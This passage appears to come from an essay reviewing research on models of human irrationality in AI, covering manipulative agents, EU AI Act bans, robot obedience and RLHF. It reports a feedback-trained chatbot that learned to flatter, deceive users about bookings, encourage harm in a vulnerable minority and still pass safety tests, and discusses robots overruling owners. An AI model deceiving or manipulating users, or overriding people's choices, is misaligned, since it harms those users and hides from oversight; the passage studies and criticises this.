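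In another task, people pressed a key when they saw a common signal and held back when they saw a rare one. The agent could choose only the timing of the rare signals, and it had no information about the individual. People made 11.7 errors on average with the agent's timing, compared with 9.5 when the signals came in random order.

The third task was an investment game in which people decided how much money to entrust to the agent. An agent trained to maximise its own earnings made more money than one that repaid people at random. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another agent to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap. The same method can therefore do good or harm, depending on the goal its designers choose.

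Fitted models seem more useful for exploiting people than simple built-in ones. In simulations of the task with the squares, an agent trained on the model fitted to people got that model to choose the target 76.4% of the time. An agent trained on a textbook formula for trial-and-error learning got it to do so 58.1% of the time. The comparison favours the first agent, which was tested on the model it had trained on, but its success with real people suggests that much of the advantage was genuine.

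A built-in model can still help someone exploit a known bias. For example, a seller can use prospect theory alone to guess that many people will overpay for insurance against an unlikely loss. However, an auditor can read the theory's formula, while the weaknesses captured by a network fitted to data may be hard to see. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to audit systems for covert steering that exploits such weaknesses, using small networks whose workings are easier to interpret.

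### Chatbots that learn whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also learn to exploit people even if its designers don't intend it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama 3 on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, using repeated rounds of KTO, the training method based on prospect theory's value curve. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all conversations at the start.

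| Type of conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Talking through personal problems | Encourage harmful wishes, such as a wish to use drugs |
| Booking a trip | Say that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Discussing politics | Agree strongly with the user, even on extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the conversations about personal problems more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving the others good advice.

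This makes the harm difficult to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

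The users were simulated, and the susceptible ones were often described as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result still held when these traits were left out of the descriptions. They also argue that the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority of users, since the model learned to target even a very small group. Paid raters should be harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

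### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An agent that costs someone a few cents in an experiment would not meet the harm condition, but a chatbot that encourages drug use might.

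The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a separate ban on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a toy that encourages children to take part in dangerous challenges.

Neither ban fits Williams and colleagues' chatbot perfectly. The ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, but it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and nobody intended this chatbot to manipulate people. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not list gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, although it would cover some gullible people because of their age or a disability.

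Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and breaching them can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. A year later, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The rules on enforcement began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) says that most of the member states consulted saw no need yet to change the Act's list of bans, partly because they had little practical experience of them.

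### When a robot should disobey

In its written reasoning, Williams and colleagues' chatbot almost always presented its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A system that sincerely tries to help can also do harm if it wrongly treats a person's choice as a mistake.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared a robot that follows every order with one that infers from the orders what the person wants and acts on that. They proved that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order and the robot's model of the person is right, the robot that makes the best use of the orders serves the person better on average than the obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying.

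For example, suppose a robot's owner always prefers coffee to tea by 1 unit and follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. The owner orders coffee on 73% of days and tea, by mistake, on the other 27%. An obedient robot brings the wrong drink on those days. A robot that has learned the owner's preference brings coffee every day, which is worth an average of 0.27 units more per day to the owner.

Now suppose the owner makes no mistakes, but has a sore throat on 27% of days and prefers tea by 1 unit on those days. The record of orders could look the same. If the robot's model does not include the owner's health, the robot will still conclude that tea is a mistake and bring coffee every day, so the owner will lose an average of 0.27 units per day instead of gaining 0.27.

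Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where a person's wishes depended on ten features of each option. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

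Assuming the wrong β did less damage. It did not change the robot's actions if the robot chose the reward function that best explained the orders, but it could if the robot also took its prior beliefs into account.

Milli and colleagues also suggest that a robot should obey for a trial period while it checks its model. A robot that picks the reward function that best fits a single order should nearly always agree with that order. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, a robot that obeyed the first ten orders and made this check did better when its model was missing features, and did no worse in the long run when it wasn't.

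The check would not help with the sore throat, however. A single order for tea is easy to explain as a preference for tea, so nothing would seem wrong. The robot would do better to ask whether the owner really wants tea today.

This risk is greater with built-in models, because a stated bias gives the system a reason to discount certain choices. A fitted model by itself only predicts that the owner will order tea 27% of the time, which gives the robot no reason to overrule the owner. But people can read a stated bias and dispute it, which is harder if the rule is hidden in a network.

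### Are there true preferences to recover?

Critics describe this kind of correction as "laundering" preferences. The system takes people's choices, removes whatever looks like error, and treats the result as what they really want.

People may not have the complete and consistent preferences that laundering assumes their biases distort. Someone who has never considered what a 75% chance of $80 is worth, for example, may form a view only when asked. If so, removing the bias does not reveal an earlier, better answer. The system has to supply one from its designers' idea of a rational person, and then acts on it as if it were the person's own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from their values and reasons.

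One reply is that a system cannot accept every choice, because people's choices conflict. Someone may plan to wait for $110 but take $100 when the day comes, and an assistant that manages their money can follow only one of those choices. Another reply is that designers can limit corrections to errors the person would recognise. Someone walking to a noodle shop that has closed would want to know, and designers don't need a theory of true preferences to see that. Bernheim and colleagues' definition of an improvable choice is similarly cautious, because it leaves the person's goals unchanged.

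These replies are convincing for false beliefs and bad arithmetic, but less so for impatience and caution, because it may be unclear which of two conflicting choices was the mistake. In such cases, an assistant can explain what it has noticed and let the person decide.

### Modelling reasons and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want models of people to represent more than preferences. A reward function puts everything on a single scale, but someone deciding between a better job and living near a sick parent may have no common scale for comparing the two. A model could give each option a range of values instead of one number. It could also learn the concepts people use to evaluate their options, such as fairness or kindness, and how these concepts lead to a choice.

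Lists of biases are incomplete, and behaviour alone cannot show which choices are mistakes. One proposal is therefore to use resource-rational analysis to limit the errors a system can infer. The model would then favour explanations in which people make good use of limited time and computing power.

They also argue that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help decide those norms. A general assistant, for example, should try to be a good assistant instead of maximising an estimate of its user's preferences. By that standard, the household robot might question an order for tea, but it would not bring coffee instead without saying so.

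Norms would protect people from some kinds of overruling, but the robot would still need a model of its owner to know which drink to suggest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Agreeing on norms is also difficult, and the people with the most influence over the negotiations could impose their values on everyone else. The paper presents these ideas as a research agenda, not a finished method.

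### Changing people to fit the model

If people do not behave as a model assumes, designers can change the model or try to change how people respond. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

The participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game, and a system learned a reward function from their choices. Each move scored −1, a coin scored +1 and reaching the goal scored +50. Suppose one path goes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for a total of −2, while another goes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. A model based on total reward predicts that people will prefer the path with the coin, whereas a model based on the quality of the decisions predicts that they will prefer the other path, because it ends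 six moves closer to the goal.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards each model in turn. The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended model better than a comparison group's choices did.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Closer to the total-reward model | Closer to the decision-quality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed people the relevant score for each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
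| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The last change was very small. The comparison group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?", while another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to move people towards a third model significantly moved them towards the decision-quality model instead. Designers may therefore influence people's answers unintentionally.

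Changing people's answers usually helped the system learn a better reward function, but not always. After people learned to judge paths by total reward, the system did worse with their choices in the same game than with the comparison group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to identify rewards under the total-reward model.

The researchers say that their method changes how people express their preferences, not what they want. This is plausible in the game, because they told participants how many points everything was worth. It is harder to establish when people compare chatbot answers, because there is no known score and people may form their preferences as they read the question. Asking which answer is more satisfying right now could produce a different chatbot from asking which gives better advice, and the developer could not be sure that either question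 had left people's preferences unchanged.

Every question influences people's answers to some degree, so the ethical issue is partly the purpose of that influence. In the second game, untrained people's choices fitted the decision-quality model better than trained people's choices fitted the total-reward model. Yet the total-reward model is more common in RLHF and simpler to use. Designers who train people to follow it may be moving them away from their own way of judging to suit the algorithm. The model would then predict people's choices more accurately, but it would not describe their ordinary judgements any better.

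Giving people accurate information is easier to defend. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that influencing people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do changed their preferences. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly might prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference could go over the edge. Telling people how well the car is likely to drive changes their answers, but it also helps them say what they would want if they knew the facts.

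The temptation to reshape people to fit a model is strongest when the model's irrationality is built in, because its form is fixed in advance. A fitted model can adapt to how people already judge, but it can also learn from behaviour that the system has influenced. If a navigation app keeps recommending road A, it will record more trips there, and its model may count those trips as evidence that drivers like the road.

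### People missing from the data

Both kinds of model depend on the people researchers happen to study. Prospect theory's usual curves, for example, come from graduate students' choices. Many larger experiments recruit people who do short paid tasks online, so they miss anyone without internet access or the time to take part.

Researchers also tend to leave out people who seem confused or careless. In the task with common and rare signals, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the model and tested the agent using only participants who made fewer than 32 errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed people who failed attention or comprehension checks. There are good reasons to do this in an experiment, but it can remove the people whose mistakes an assistant most needs to anticipate.

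A model can predict a minority's choices badly even when its training data includes them, if it cannot distinguish them from everyone else. Suppose 90% of the people in a dataset choose a certain option 80% of the time, and the other 10% choose it 30% of the time. A single model fitted to all of them will predict 75% for everyone, which is 5 percentage points too low for the majority and 45 too high for the minority. Its average accuracy may still look good.

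Peng and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in their digital twins, which were more accurate at predicting the answers of people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. Differences between groups may also explain why Dezfouli and colleagues' agent was less successful with real people (70%) than with the fitted model (76.4%), since the two figures come from different sets of participants.

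More data from the missing groups would help a fitted model. If a built-in model's formula has the wrong form for those people, adjusting a number such as β will not correct it.

A model that fits people poorly may partly protect them from exploitation, since an agent trained on it is worse at steering them. But the agent is also more likely to overrule them, because their ordinary choices look like mistakes under the model. For example, a budgeting assistant built around people who save for themselves might treat someone's monthly payments to relatives abroad as impulse spending and try to stop them.
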